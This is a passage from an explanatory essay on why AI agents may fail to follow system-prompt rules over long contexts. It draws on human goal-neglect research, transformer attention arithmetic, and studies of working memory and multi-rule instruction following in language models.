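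Of 90 adults, 15 ignored the sign throughout the first block of 12 trials, and 14 of those 15 stayed on the side where they had started. All 15 could state the rule correctly afterwards. They had also had two labels on the table in front of them, MINUS to the left and PLUS to the right. Five of seven patients with frontal-lobe damage failed in the same way.

Reminders helped seven of the fifteen begin to follow the rule. The experimenter had everyone repeat it and asked half of them about the sign after each of the next trials. In a group of 41 people in their sixties, everyone eventually followed the rule once the experimenter pointed out their errors, so it was within their abilities. Towse, Lewis and Knowles (2007), in *When knowledge is not enough*, found that preschool children can also recover from goal neglect, and that neglect depends on how clear the signal's meaning is.

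In 2008, Duncan and his colleagues studied what makes people neglect a rule. Bhandari and Duncan (2013) describe one of the experiments in *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour*. People saw two digits, each surrounded by a coloured shape. If the shapes matched in only colour or only form, they had to press a key on the side of the larger digit. If the shapes matched in both or neither, they had to do nothing. One group also learned a rule for digits without shapes, but was then told these would not appear in the main test. Both groups then did the same task, but the group that had learned the extra rule was much more likely to neglect part of it, because its instructions had contained more requirements.

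A later experiment measured how often people fail to follow a rule they know. In *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012) taught 88 people two tasks with five rules each, and questioned them until they got every rule right. The researchers counted a rule as neglected if a person responded correctly on fewer than a quarter of the trials that called for it. That happened in 28 percent of cases, and in 65 percent of those the person could still state the rule at the end.

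The effect of extra instructions isn't settled. Iveson, Della Sala and colleagues (2017) reported three experiments in *Goal neglect, fluid intelligence and processing speed*, which used the letter task with 243 younger and older adults and gave them three, four or five instructions. The extra instructions made no reliable difference to neglect. Iveson and colleagues suggest that people in the 2008 research struggled because they had to keep two overlapping sets of rules apart, regardless of the total number of rules.

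Bhandari and Duncan's own results also count against a simple limit on the total number of rules. They combined pairs of small tasks and added extra rules to one task in each pair. When the total number of rules was equal, people applied the critical rule correctly 82.8 percent of the time if the extra rules belonged to the same task as the critical rule, and 92.4 percent if they belonged to the other task.

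Goal neglect is evidence that competing requirements can stop a person from following a rule they still know, but not that rules fade over a long job. Baddeley and Duncan found that people who had followed the sign correctly once hardly ever stopped. In Bhandari and Duncan's experiments, the people who failed badly were inconsistent at first and settled into the wrong response over about ten trials. An agent that follows a rule early in a long episode and breaks it later shows the opposite pattern.

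It isn't clear that people follow later instructions better, either. When Baddeley and Duncan added a second task, responding to dots, people missed an average of 3.17 dots if they had heard about the dots first and 6.61 if they had heard second. But in the 2012 experiment, people neglected the last of the five rules least often, though the rules also differed in content.

Goal neglect also may not come from the focus of attention. Duncan's 2008 explanation relies on a "task model", a mental plan that holds the whole set of instructions and lasts for the entire session. Cowan's focus is too small and too changeable to hold such a plan. In the 2012 experiment, people's scores on a test of memory for coloured dots, taken from Cowan's research, correlated only 0.32 with how well they followed the rules.

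### Five predictions to check in a machine

Applying the corrected theory to an agent means assuming that the model has something like a focus of attention, and that the rest of its context serves as activated long-term memory. The rival account is dilution, in which every added token takes a little attention away from the system prompt. In the simplest version, all tokens count equally, so a rule's influence depends on the fraction of the context it takes up. The two accounts differ on five points.

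1. The loss should come after a few new items and then level off. Human priming has roughly this shape. In an experiment by McKone and Dennis, people recognised a repeated word faster than a new one, and this advantage shrank as more items came between the two appearances, but only up to several items. Under dilution, the rule should keep losing influence for as long as the context grows, and each doubling of the context should halve its share. A sharp fall near the start fits both accounts, so the telling measurements come later, for example between 20,000 and 200,000 tokens.

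2. The number of new items should matter, and their length should not. Four demands of ten words each should do as much damage as four demands of a hundred words each. Dilution predicts about ten times as much added competition from the longer set. An experimenter has to decide in advance what counts as one item for the model. Otherwise, they could explain away any result by counting the chunks differently afterwards.

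3. Grouping rules into one chunk should protect them. Suppose an operator replaces five rules of 20 tokens each with the single instruction "treat this as a sealed bid", which the model already associates with all five. The focus account predicts better compliance, because one chunk takes up less room than five. Dilution predicts worse compliance, because the instruction has shrunk from 100 tokens to fewer than ten. Merely listing related rules together may not be enough. Bhandari and Duncan presented their rules either task by task or mixed together, and it made no difference to neglect.

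4. A cue should restore the rule, even if the cue doesn't repeat it. "Check who the recipient is" should help the email agent almost as much as the full rule would. In the simplest version of dilution, this sentence just adds a few more tokens and makes the rule's share slightly smaller. A model that gives more weight to relevant text could still respond to the cue without having a limited focus, so a positive result would rule out only the simplest version. The experimenter would also have to try the cue in a context without the rule, since a reminder to check the recipient might make any model more careful.

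5. Recall should outlast compliance. A direct question about the rule is a strong cue, while an ordinary request may be a weak one, so the agent should be able to state the rule long after it has begun to break it. If dilution weakens the rule for every purpose, recall and compliance should both decline as the context grows. This is the least decisive of the five predictions. Stating a rule may simply take less influence than resisting a request does, and an agent could also state a rule perfectly while something else outweighed it.

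### A long log or five short demands

The two accounts predict different results in a thought experiment. Suppose the email agent has a context of 2,000 tokens, 50 of which state the rule about outside addresses, and the employee is about to ask it to send the contract to Maria Ortiz. In one case, the agent first opens a 20,000-token shipping log unrelated to the request. In the other, the employee first makes five short demands, 100 tokens in all: write in French, stay under 80 words, attach the March invoice, use the new letterhead and mention the delivery date.

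A person would probably skim the log and soon ignore it, so it would take up little of the focus of attention. The five demands are all relevant but mostly unrelated, and together they exceed the limit of four chunks, so they should displace the early instruction more than the log does. A simple dilution account predicts the reverse, because the log makes the context eleven times as long while the demands add only 5 percent. Putting the demands inside the log gives a useful fourth condition.

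| Before the final request | Context in tokens | Rule's share of the context | If a limited focus matters | If only dilution matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,000 | 2.5% | Rule works | Rule works |
| Shipping log | 22,000 | 0.23% | Rule works | Rule weakens |
| Five short demands | 2,100 | 2.4% | Rule weakens | Rule works |
| Five demands within a log of the same total length | 22,000 | 0.23% | Rule weakens | Rule weakens |

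If the final request mentions an outside lawyer, that wording could cue the rule and hide any effect of the demands. Even the weaker wording might bring the rule back for a person who isn't too busy. *The effect of stress on prospective memory in robotic command and control* describes two experiments by Harrison and colleagues, who encouraged people to rely on spontaneous retrieval while doing a second task. A moderately demanding second task didn't impair retrieval, but the very demanding task of generating random numbers did. Five simple demands may be closer to the moderate task, in which case the experiment would need harder ones.

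The demands could also cause a violation without displacing anything. An agent satisfying five requirements for an email has five reasons to send one, and these might outweigh a rule whose influence has not weakened. To separate the two explanations, the experimenter could have the agent complete the five demands on an earlier, internal email and then make the request about Maria Ortiz on its own. The demands would still be the most recent items in the context, but they would no longer be reasons to send the contract. If the agent then kept the rule, competition between active demands would be the better explanation. If it still broke the rule, while a single demand of the same total length did not cause a violation, the result would be hard to explain without some limit on the number of items.

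## How transformer attention divides its weight as the context grows

A real transformer gives some tokens thousands of times more weight than others, whereas the dilution account in the thought experiment counted every token equally. The system prompt's share of the weight therefore depends on both the length of the context and the scores that each attention head computes. A short formula shows how the two combine.

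### Queries, keys and values

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. Attention is the only step that brings information from other tokens into that vector. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first transformer, which was built around attention and designed for machine translation.

An attention head computes a query from the current token, and a key and a value from every token up to that point. The query represents the kind of information that would help at this position, the key represents the kind of information a token contains, and the value is the information the token passes on. These descriptions are loose, because the numbers are learned in training and many have no clear meaning. When the email agent is about to write a recipient's address, for example, a head's query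 might match the keys of tokens about recipients, including those in the rule about outside addresses.

To measure the match, the head multiplies the query and the key number by number, adds up the products and divides by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the two vectors. The result is the token's score. A function called softmax then turns scores into attention weights by raising $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Finally, the head adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. For a query $q$, keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$:

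$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{m} e^{s_m}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 67, 24 and 9 percent. If a fourth token arrives with a score of 2, the first token's weight falls to 40 percent, although its score hasn't changed. The weights must sum to 1, so any weight a new token gets comes from the others. But no weight reaches zero, because each is proportional to $e$ raised to the token's score, which is always positive. Every token in the context, including an early instruction, stays readable at every step.

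Some recent models do not apply full attention to all earlier tokens in every layer. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a scoring step that takes little compute ranks all the earlier tokens, and the main attention step uses only the highest-ranked ones, 2,048 of them according to *LiteTopK* (2026). *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in which 21 layers select 512 entries each and 20 others use a copy of the context compressed 128 to 1. Other models combine full-attention layers with layers that keep a running record of fixed size. The model card for *Kimi K3* lists 24 full-attention layers and 69 fixed-size layers, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) has a similar ratio, with three fixed-size layers for each full-attention layer.

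In the fixed-size layers, the model can no longer read old tokens individually, and their combined record decays as new tokens arrive. If part of the record lost 0.1 percent per token, about 1/22,000 of that part would remain after 10,000 tokens. The model learns a separate decay rate for each row of the record, so some information can last much longer. The arithmetic below applies to full attention.

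### A formula for the prompt's share

Suppose a system prompt has $P$ tokens, and each scores $b$ points higher than each of the $N$ other tokens in the context. Adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so the other tokens can have a score of 0 and the prompt tokens a score of $b$. Each of the others then contributes $e^0 = 1$ to the total, and each prompt token contributes $e^b$. The prompt's attention share is

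$$A = \frac{P e^b}{P e^b + N}$$

For a prompt of 500 tokens, the formula gives these shares:

| Total context in tokens | Other tokens ($N$) | Share with $b = 0$ | Share with $b = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 5% | 89% |
| 100,000 | 99,500 | 0.5% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | 999,500 | 0.05% | 7% |

With an advantage of 5, each prompt token weighs as much as 148 ordinary tokens, and the whole prompt weighs as much as about 74,000. The prompt's share of attention stays above half until the rest of the context reaches about 74,000 tokens. Doubling the context from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens lowers the share only from 89 to 79 percent, while doubling it from one million to two million nearly halves the share, from 6.9 to 3.6 percent.

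The earlier rule that doubling the context halves the share therefore holds only when the scores are equal or the context is already very long. With $b = 5$, dilution predicts that the share falls slowly at first, then drops from 79 percent at 20,000 tokens to 27 percent at 200,000. A limited focus predicts an early loss followed by a plateau over the same range.

Written as odds, the formula is even simpler:

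$$\frac{A}{1-A} = \frac{P}{N}\,e^b$$

If $N$ grows tenfold, $e^b$ must also grow tenfold to keep the odds the same, so $b$ must rise by $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. The prompt would need an advantage of about 7.3 at 100,000 tokens and 9.7 at a million to keep its 89 percent share.

An attention head can't increase a token's score advantage indefinitely. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković et al., 2024) proves that if the gap between the highest and lowest scores never exceeds $\delta$, each of $n$ tokens has a weight between $e^{-\delta}/n$ and $e^{\delta}/n$. It also shows that the gap has such a limit in any standard transformer with a finite vocabulary, so every token's weight must shrink towards zero as the context grows.

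The context length at which attention must spread out depends on $\delta$, the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores. Veličković and colleagues gave Google's small Gemma 2B model a code file of about 4,000 tokens and found an average gap of 5.7 across its heads, with a maximum of 14.8. In the best case, where one token has the top score and a million others have the lowest, a gap of 5.7 would give that token 0.03 percent of the weight, and a gap of 14.8 would give it about 72 percent. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026), a proof about how a prompt's trace fades, reports even larger gaps in the small Pythia-160m model, with medians of 17 to 18 in some early layers. With gaps this large, the bound allows a token almost any weight at the context lengths agents use today. A large gap doesn't guarantee the prompt a high score, though, because the top score may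 go to another token.

### From share of the text to influence

Rivasseau (2025), in *Invasive Context Engineering to Control Large Language Models*, makes the common argument for fading but reports no experiments. The system prompt has a fixed length $s$ and the context has a growing length $l$, so $s/l$ tends to zero. Rivasseau infers that the model's attention to the prompt falls in the same proportion, and that the prompt's influence falls too. Rivasseau proposes repeating the instructions as the context grows. A 50-token reminder every 1,000 tokens would keep them at about 5 percent of the text, however long it gets.

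The argument assumes equal scores ($b = 0$), but its conclusion about the limit holds under a much weaker condition. *LaPA²* (2025) shows that a fixed prefix's share of the weight eventually falls in proportion to $1/l$ whenever the ratio of the prefix's average $e^{\text{score}}$ to that of the other tokens is bounded. At 100,000 tokens, however, a prompt with a score advantage of 5 still has 43 percent of the weight, compared with 0.5 percent if the scores were equal.

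Competing tokens also have unequal scores. Each counts as $e^{\text{score}}$ ordinary tokens, so $N$ in the formula should be a weighted total. In the thought experiment, the five short demands came to only 100 tokens. If a head gives them a score advantage of 5, they compete as strongly as 14,800 ordinary tokens, about three-quarters of the 20,000 in the shipping log. Dilution could therefore weaken the rule after five short demands, a result that the simplest version attributed only to a limited focus. Making the demands longer without adding more of them would still distinguish the two accounts.

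Rivasseau's argument also treats the model as having a single head. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest Llama 3.1 model has 16,128 heads in 126 layers. Each head divides its own total weight of 1. If one head in a hundred puts 90 percent of its weight on the rule and the rest put 0.05 percent on it, the average is below 1 percent, but that one head may be enough to change the email.

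A token's attention weight does not determine its effect by itself. A head multiplies each weight by a value vector, so a large weight on a very small vector adds almost nothing. Later layers may amplify what the head adds or leave it unused. A rule can also act indirectly, because the representations of tokens after it include some of its content, and later tokens can attend to those tokens.

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the effect of attention. The researchers trained a small model to read a collection of documents and output the code of the one that answered a question. As the collection grew from 500 documents to 10,000 (about a million tokens), the model's accuracy on one set of questions fell from 95.8 to 0.2 percent. In the layer where the model selects the first digit of its answer, the correct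 document's contribution, measured with the value vectors included, fell from 0.91 to 0.01 of the output's size. The output shrank by only about a third, so material from other documents had largely replaced the correct one's.

The heads failed at different rates. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer still scored the correct document highest for 33 percent of the questions, but the heads' summed scores did so for 6 percent. The layer still contained some information about which document was correct, but the model could no longer use it.

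The experiment shows that dilution can do real damage, but its conditions were harsher than those a system prompt usually faces. The researchers had trained the model on collections of only 256 documents. The larger collections also contained more documents chosen to resemble the right answer. Each question had 24 of these in the full collection of 10,000, but an average of only about 0.25 in a collection of 500. A conventional search model, which has no shared softmax over the documents, fell from 95.5 to 20.2 percent on the same test, so much of the difficulty came from the documents themselves. Most of an agent's mail and tool results would resemble its rules less closely than these documents resembled the right answer.

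### Tokens that take weight and give little

The token that gets the most weight often carries almost no information. In most transformers, many heads give much of their weight to the first token in the context, typically a marker for the start of the text. This token is called an attention sink, which *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines as a token with a large weight but a small contribution. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the first token drew 46.7 percent of the attention in a 15-billion-parameter model, averaged over layers, and 83 percent in one layer. Among 4,000 tokens, a single token needs a score advantage of about 8 to draw 47 percent, so models can learn large advantages.

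Sinks form partly because the weights have to sum to 1, even when no token matches the query. A head can put the unneeded weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, which keeps the head's output small. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vectors are much smaller than those of other tokens. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise puts its weight on the start marker.

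The first token is a convenient place for a sink because every later token can attend to it. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also keep the tokens' vectors from becoming too alike as the layers mix them. When they removed the start marker from Gemma 7B's input, replacing one word, such as "greatest" with "best", changed the vectors of other tokens much more than it did with the marker in place. Larger models also rely on sinks more. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 80 percent of their weight on average was 46 percent in the smallest Llama 3.1 model and 78 percent in the largest.

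Attention sinks can distort measurements of a system prompt's share of attention, because both sit at the start of the context. If the prompt's total includes the first token, the prompt may appear to hold half of the attention when its instructions get almost none.

A model no longer has to form a sink. Qiu and colleagues added a gate that multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, so the head can contribute almost nothing without a sink. This cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) notes that Qwen3-Next and related models now use the gate, and so do Kimi K3's full-attention layers. Removing a sink frees weight for other tokens, but doesn't by itself favour the system prompt over the mail. If two tokens' scores stay the same, their weights grow in the same proportion, because the ratio between the weights depends only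 on the difference between the scores.

### Distance and the middle of the context

The attention formula contains no information about word order, so models need some other way to represent position. Most now use rotary encodings, which rotate pairs of numbers in the query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. One pair then contributes

$$r\cos(\theta m + \varphi)$$

to the score, before the division by $\sqrt{d}$. Here $m$ is the distance between the two tokens, $\theta$ is the pair's rate of rotation, $r$ is the product of the two pairs' lengths, and $\varphi$ is the angle between them before any rotation.

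Researchers disagree about whether this makes attention decay with distance. The argument for decay starts with a query and key that match perfectly at distance zero, where every cosine equals 1. As the distance grows, the pairs rotate at different rates and their contributions increasingly cancel. The counterargument is that training can choose other starting angles, so that the match is best at some greater distance, or make a head rely on pairs that hardly rotate. At a common setting, the slowest pair turns by about 0.1 radian over 1,000 tokens, which lowers its contribution from a perfect match by half a percent.

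The formula therefore allows scores to fall with distance but doesn't require it. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that heads need different rates of rotation, which is another reason not to expect one decay curve for a whole model. Where scores do fall with distance, the loss adds to dilution, and a drop of 2.3 points reduces a prompt's attention weight as much as a tenfold longer context does. Kimi K3 has no position encodings, because the decay in its fixed-size layers already conveys order.

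When models had to find a fact in a long text, however, they answered questions well if the fact was near the beginning or end of the context and poorly if it was in the middle, according to experiments reviewed in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026). Large models usually do better with facts at the end than at the beginning. A system prompt is therefore better placed than a rule that arrives halfway through an episode, though it may still do worse than the latest message.

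The weakness in the middle was found in older models, but *FocuSFT* (2026) still treats it as an established problem. It also reports that after ordinary fine-tuning, only 13.5 percent of a model's attention went to the content of its context, while a modified method raised this to 41.4 percent. Gates seem to help with long inputs. At 128,000 tokens, Qiu's gated model scored 58.8 on the long-context test RULER, compared with 31.7 without the gate. It is less clear whether gates even out the effect of position. Rizwan and colleagues trained four models and found that the size of the sink and the preference for certain positions changed independently. But their models had only about a million parameters and didn't reproduce the gate's known effect on sinks, so the result may not carry over to large ones.

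### Raising the scores as the context grows

The prompt needs 2.3 more points of advantage to keep its share each time the context grows tenfold. One remedy is to increase the advantage automatically as the context grows. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) multiplies every score by $s \ln n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $s$ is a constant that each head can learn. With $s = 0.43$, a value from one of the paper's examples, the multiplier is about 4 at 10,000 tokens, 5 at 100,000 and 6 at a million. Each tenfold increase in length therefore adds the prompt's original advantage once more, so the prompt's share holds steady or grows if that advantage is at least 2.3 points.

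Nakanishi reached this formula by letting a 162-million-parameter model learn a separate multiplier for each length. The multipliers closely followed the logarithm of the length. Models trained with the new softmax on 1,024 tokens could find a planted fact fairly reliably in contexts up to ten times as long. Switching an already trained model to the new softmax brought only part of the benefit.

Later tests support the idea but also show its limits. In the document experiment by Gollapudi and colleagues, scaling the scores raised accuracy at 10,000 documents from 0.2 percent to about 17 percent, but the correct document's share of attention rose only from 0.18 to 1.9 percent. *AdaRoPE* argues that one scaling rule for all heads is inadequate because some heads need a sharper focus than others. *SharpDraft* (autumn 2026) describes a variant that scales queries to keep small, fast models accurate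 as they draft long texts for larger ones.

Multiplying attention scores by a larger number shifts weight towards tokens that already score higher. If a head scores the employee's urgent request above the rule, the larger multiplier widens the gap between them and the rule loses weight.

### How close this comes to a human focus

Cowan's focus and a transformer's attention both select from a larger body of information, but their limits differ:

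| | Cowan's focus of attention | Full attention in a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | About three to five chunks | Every token in the context, with unequal weights |
| Effect of new material | Can displace an item | Takes weight from other tokens but removes none |
| Selections at one time | One small set | A separate set of weights in each of many heads |
| What is fixed | Roughly the number of chunks | The total weight in each head |
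| How an item returns | A cue or deliberate effort brings it back | Its key matches a later query |

Because its weights have a fixed total, attention looks more like the shared supply in resource theories of human memory than like Cowan's slots. The resemblance is limited, because a person can't sharpen a memory that has become vague just by needing it, whereas a transformer keeps the rule's keys and values and computes new weights for every token it writes. The rule might get 0.05 percent of a head's weight while the agent sorts invoices and 90 percent when it fills in a recipient a moment later.

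In this respect, transformer attention is more like spontaneously remembering an intention than holding one in mind. A request that names Maria Ortiz may produce a query that matches the rule poorly, much as a non-focal cue often fails to remind a person of an intention.

DeepSeek's selection of 2,048 tokens is closer to a set of slots, but it has hundreds of times more slots than Cowan allows. The model also refills them for every token, so a rule left out at one step can return at the next. The fixed-size layers in Kimi K3 can lose information permanently, although its full-attention layers still have access to the original text.

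Even full attention may have a practical limit on how many tokens it can single out. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025) describes attention as a selector with finite resolution, which works well while the important tokens are a small fraction of the context and gets worse as that fraction grows. Such a limit depends on the length of the context, whereas Cowan's limit of four chunks is the same however much a person has read.

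## Whether language models have a limited focus of their own

A model with full attention can read every earlier token, but it may be able to use only a few of them at a time. Ordinary memory tests show no sign of such a limit. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), nine models scored close to the maximum on memory tasks designed for people. To imitate human forgetting, the researchers had to add a separate store with room for four entries and make the models answer from that alone.

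Language models do show limits on harder tests, such as picking out one item among many similar ones or following many rules in a single answer.

### The n-back test

In the n-back test, a person sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the one n places earlier. In a 2-back test with the letters K, R, K, the second K is a match. In 2024 Dongyu Gong and two colleagues gave the test to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. The model's performance fell sharply between 1-back and 3-back, and they concluded that its working-memory capacity was about three, close to the human figure.

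Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, suspected that the model had misunderstood the task or lost track of it. They reused the letter sequences with eight models and had each model name the letter it was comparing with the current one, which showed what task it was doing. In the 2-back test, the weakest model almost always named the letter one place back instead of two, even after a full worked example. Gemma 2 27B, a mid-level model, began correctly, but about halfway through it was naming the letter one place back more often than the right one. The more 1-back answers Hu and Lewis wrote into its earlier turns, the more likely it was to give them afterwards. GPT-3.5 was also in this middle group.

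The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, named the right letter 99 percent of the time in the 2-back test, 93 percent in the 3-back test and 57 percent in the 10-back test. Its 10-back score rose to 72 percent after worked examples of all the easier versions. A model that could hold only three letters could do little better than guess in the 10-back test. The objection therefore undermines the figure of three, but it doesn't explain why even a model that understands the task gets worse as n grows.

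### Finding the right letter and misreading it

In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) looked for the cause of the decline inside 15 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a one-sentence instruction, three solved sequences and a test sequence of 24 consonants. Gong filled in the correct answers to the earlier letters, so a model couldn't err by copying its own mistakes.

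Performance is measured as sensitivity, or $d'$:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of true matches that the model reports, $F$ is the share of non-matches that it reports as matches, and $z$ converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives a score of 0. The median model scored 2.57 at 1-back, 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back, with no sudden drop. The largest model's score fell from 4.28 to 1.15.

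Most of the errors involved lures, which are letters that match the current one but at the wrong distance. At 2-back, the median model accepted 79 percent of lures that were one place off as matches, compared with 4 percent of other non-matches. Misunderstanding the task can't explain much of this, because the answers fitted the assigned value of n best in 76 of 90 combinations of model and n. The exceptions were all small models at 4-back or beyond.

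The same errors could arise because attention is too imprecise to separate neighbouring letters, or because it reaches the right letter but information about other letters also affects the decision. Gong identified the heads that mattered most for the task and checked where they attended when a model missed a true match. In the median model, they attended elsewhere than the right letter in only 7 to 16 percent of misses, depending on n. In the largest model, however, the figure was 68 percent at 2-back. Larger models spread the task over more heads, so the top few may reveal less about them.

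The models also barely used some of the information they contained. A simple classifier trained on a model's internal state could tell true matches from lures. Given a random match and a random lure at 2-back, the classifier ranked the match higher almost every time, while the median model's own answers did so 63 percent of the time.

The most direct evidence comes from changing the models' internal states. Sharpening the attention of the main heads raised $d'$ by a median of only 0.05. Erasing half of the letter identity of every earlier item except the right one raised $d'$ by 0.60 and helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and n. At 2-back and 3-back, this erasure lowered median false alarms from 23 to 9 percent while hits stayed just over 80 percent, which corresponds to $d'$ rising from about 1.6 to 2.3. Erasing random content of the same size had almost no effect.

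Gong explains the difference with a simple model of the decision:

$$d' = \frac{S + \beta}{\sqrt{\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_z^2}}$$

$S$ is the useful signal, $\beta$ is the bias that other letters add (negative when lures push the model towards "match"), $\sigma_D^2$ is the variation those letters add, and $\sigma_z^2$ is all other noise. Erasing the other letters' content shrinks $\beta$ and $\sigma_D^2$, whichever heads brought the content in. Sharpening one head removes only the content that comes through that head, which is little if the head already attends mostly to the right letter. Erasure isn't a practical fix because the experimenter has to know the right letter in advance.

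Transformers don't necessarily get worse at this task as n rises. Gong trained small ones from scratch, and those with a single attention layer did get worse. Those with two layers and a standard way of carrying information between them scored between 6.4 and 7.2 at every n from 1 to 6. The limit in the larger models therefore seems to come from how they have learned to use their layers.

The study cites Cowan's 2001 review only as evidence that human working memory is limited. It doesn't estimate how many items a model can hold, and the smooth decline doesn't support a capacity of four items. The closest parallel in research on human working memory is the interference account.

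### Old values and new ones

Interference also occurs when a value has changed several times. If an operator changes the maximum attachment size five times in a day, the agent has to apply only the latest limit. When earlier material interferes with newer material, psychologists call it proactive interference.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates that repeatedly changed the value of each of 46 categories, such as visual art, then asked for the latest value in every category. As the number of updates per category rose from 3 to 400, each doubling lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. At low and moderate levels of interference, most wrong answers were earlier values from the same category. Telling the models to disregard earlier updates helped very little. People's accuracy on such tasks usually levels off, as expected if their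 focus of attention is small, but most models' accuracy kept falling towards zero.

In another experiment, the stream stayed the same length and only the number of categories to report changed. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report two categories, but less than 5 percent of the time when it had to report all 46. The length of the stream can't explain this drop, but the extra work of writing a longer answer might.

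Wang and Sun attribute these declines to a single limited capacity, comparable to human working memory. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models the same kind of stream, asked for either the first or the latest value, and found evidence against a single capacity. A model's resistance to interference when recalling first values correlated only weakly (0.21) with its resistance when recalling latest values. Larger models were better at recalling first values but not reliably better at recalling latest ones.

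Every model was more accurate overall on the first values than on the latest ones. With 50 values per category, average accuracy on the first value was still 96 percent. With 300, it was 25 percent for the first and 3 percent for the latest. People in comparable experiments usually show the opposite pattern, with new material disrupting their memory of old material. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that early tokens gain influence because every later token can attend to them, though they didn't test this inside the models. The gap in accuracy between first and latest values was very small in some models, including Claude Opus 4.5.

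The result is mildly encouraging for system prompts, because a rule that the operator gives once and never changes resembles a first value. It is less encouraging for rules that the operator later revises. The test measured only recall, so it doesn't show whether a model would follow the rule.

### Keeping facts attached to the right names

A model also has to remember which fact belongs to which person or account. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models a list of names paired with tasks, then asked which task belonged to one of the names. They defined capacity as the smallest number of pairs at which recall fell below the midpoint between chance and the model's score with one pair.

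Across 29 open models with up to 12 billion parameters, capacity ranged from 3 to 24, the highest value the test could register. The median was 3 for models trained with pre-2023 methods and 16 for newer ones. Size had a less consistent effect. The Pythia models stayed between 3 and 6 from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, while the Qwen2.5 models rose from 3 to 24 and then fell to 16 as size increased. Results from the older models alone might have seemed to match Cowan's number.

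*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) explains how models look up such pairs. The researchers ran a model on two similar texts, copied part of its internal state from one run to the other, and watched how the answer changed. For a text about who loves which food, they found three kinds of pointer. A positional pointer leads to, say, the second clause, a lexical pointer to the clause that contains the word in the question, and a reflexive pointer directly to the answer.

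With 20 clauses, the positional pointer worked well at the beginning and end of the list but explained only about 20 percent of answers in the middle, where its errors tended to land on neighbouring clauses. The other two pointers partly made up for this, and a combination of all three predicted the models' output probabilities with 95 percent agreement. The positional pointer gets less precise as the list grows, and nothing in this arrangement resembles a fixed number of places.

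### Many rules in one answer

An agent's system prompt may contain dozens of rules that apply at the same time. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, a study from July, asked five models to write a short essay while obeying 10 to 160 rules that a program could check. Five rules were always present: a range for the word count, an exact number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The others required or forbade particular words. The main measure was the share of essays that obeyed every rule, with 160 essays for each entry in this table:

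| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

None of the models produced a perfect essay when given 120 or 160 rules, regardless of how the rules were laid out or whether they were in the system prompt or the user's message.

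A model can follow most of its rules and still score near zero. If it follows each rule with probability $p$, and failures are independent, it follows all $N$ rules with probability $p^N$. At 95 percent per rule, a model given 80 rules for an essay follows 76 of them on average, but fewer than 2 percent of its essays follow all 80.

Multiplication explains only part of the decline. On the same assumptions, Sonnet 5's 94 percent with 10 rules implies a success rate of 99.4 percent per rule. If that rate had held, about 60 percent of its essays with 80 rules would have been perfect, but none were. The implied rate had already fallen to 96.5 percent with 40 rules, so the model followed each rule less reliably as more were added. Part of the reason may be that an essay of limited length is harder to write when it has to include or avoid dozens of particular words.

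An earlier paper, *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz and colleagues, 2025), seems to give a much higher limit. It tested 20 models by asking them to include up to 500 given words in a business report. According to *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), the best model followed 68 percent of the 500 instructions, or about 340. The two results are compatible because Jaroslawicz and colleagues counted the share of instructions followed, while Eliav counted only perfect answers. As instructions were added in the earlier test, some models stayed almost perfect up to a threshold and then deteriorated quickly, others declined steadily, and others lost most of their accuracy early. With 150 to 200 instructions, models broke the later ones noticeably more often than the early ones.

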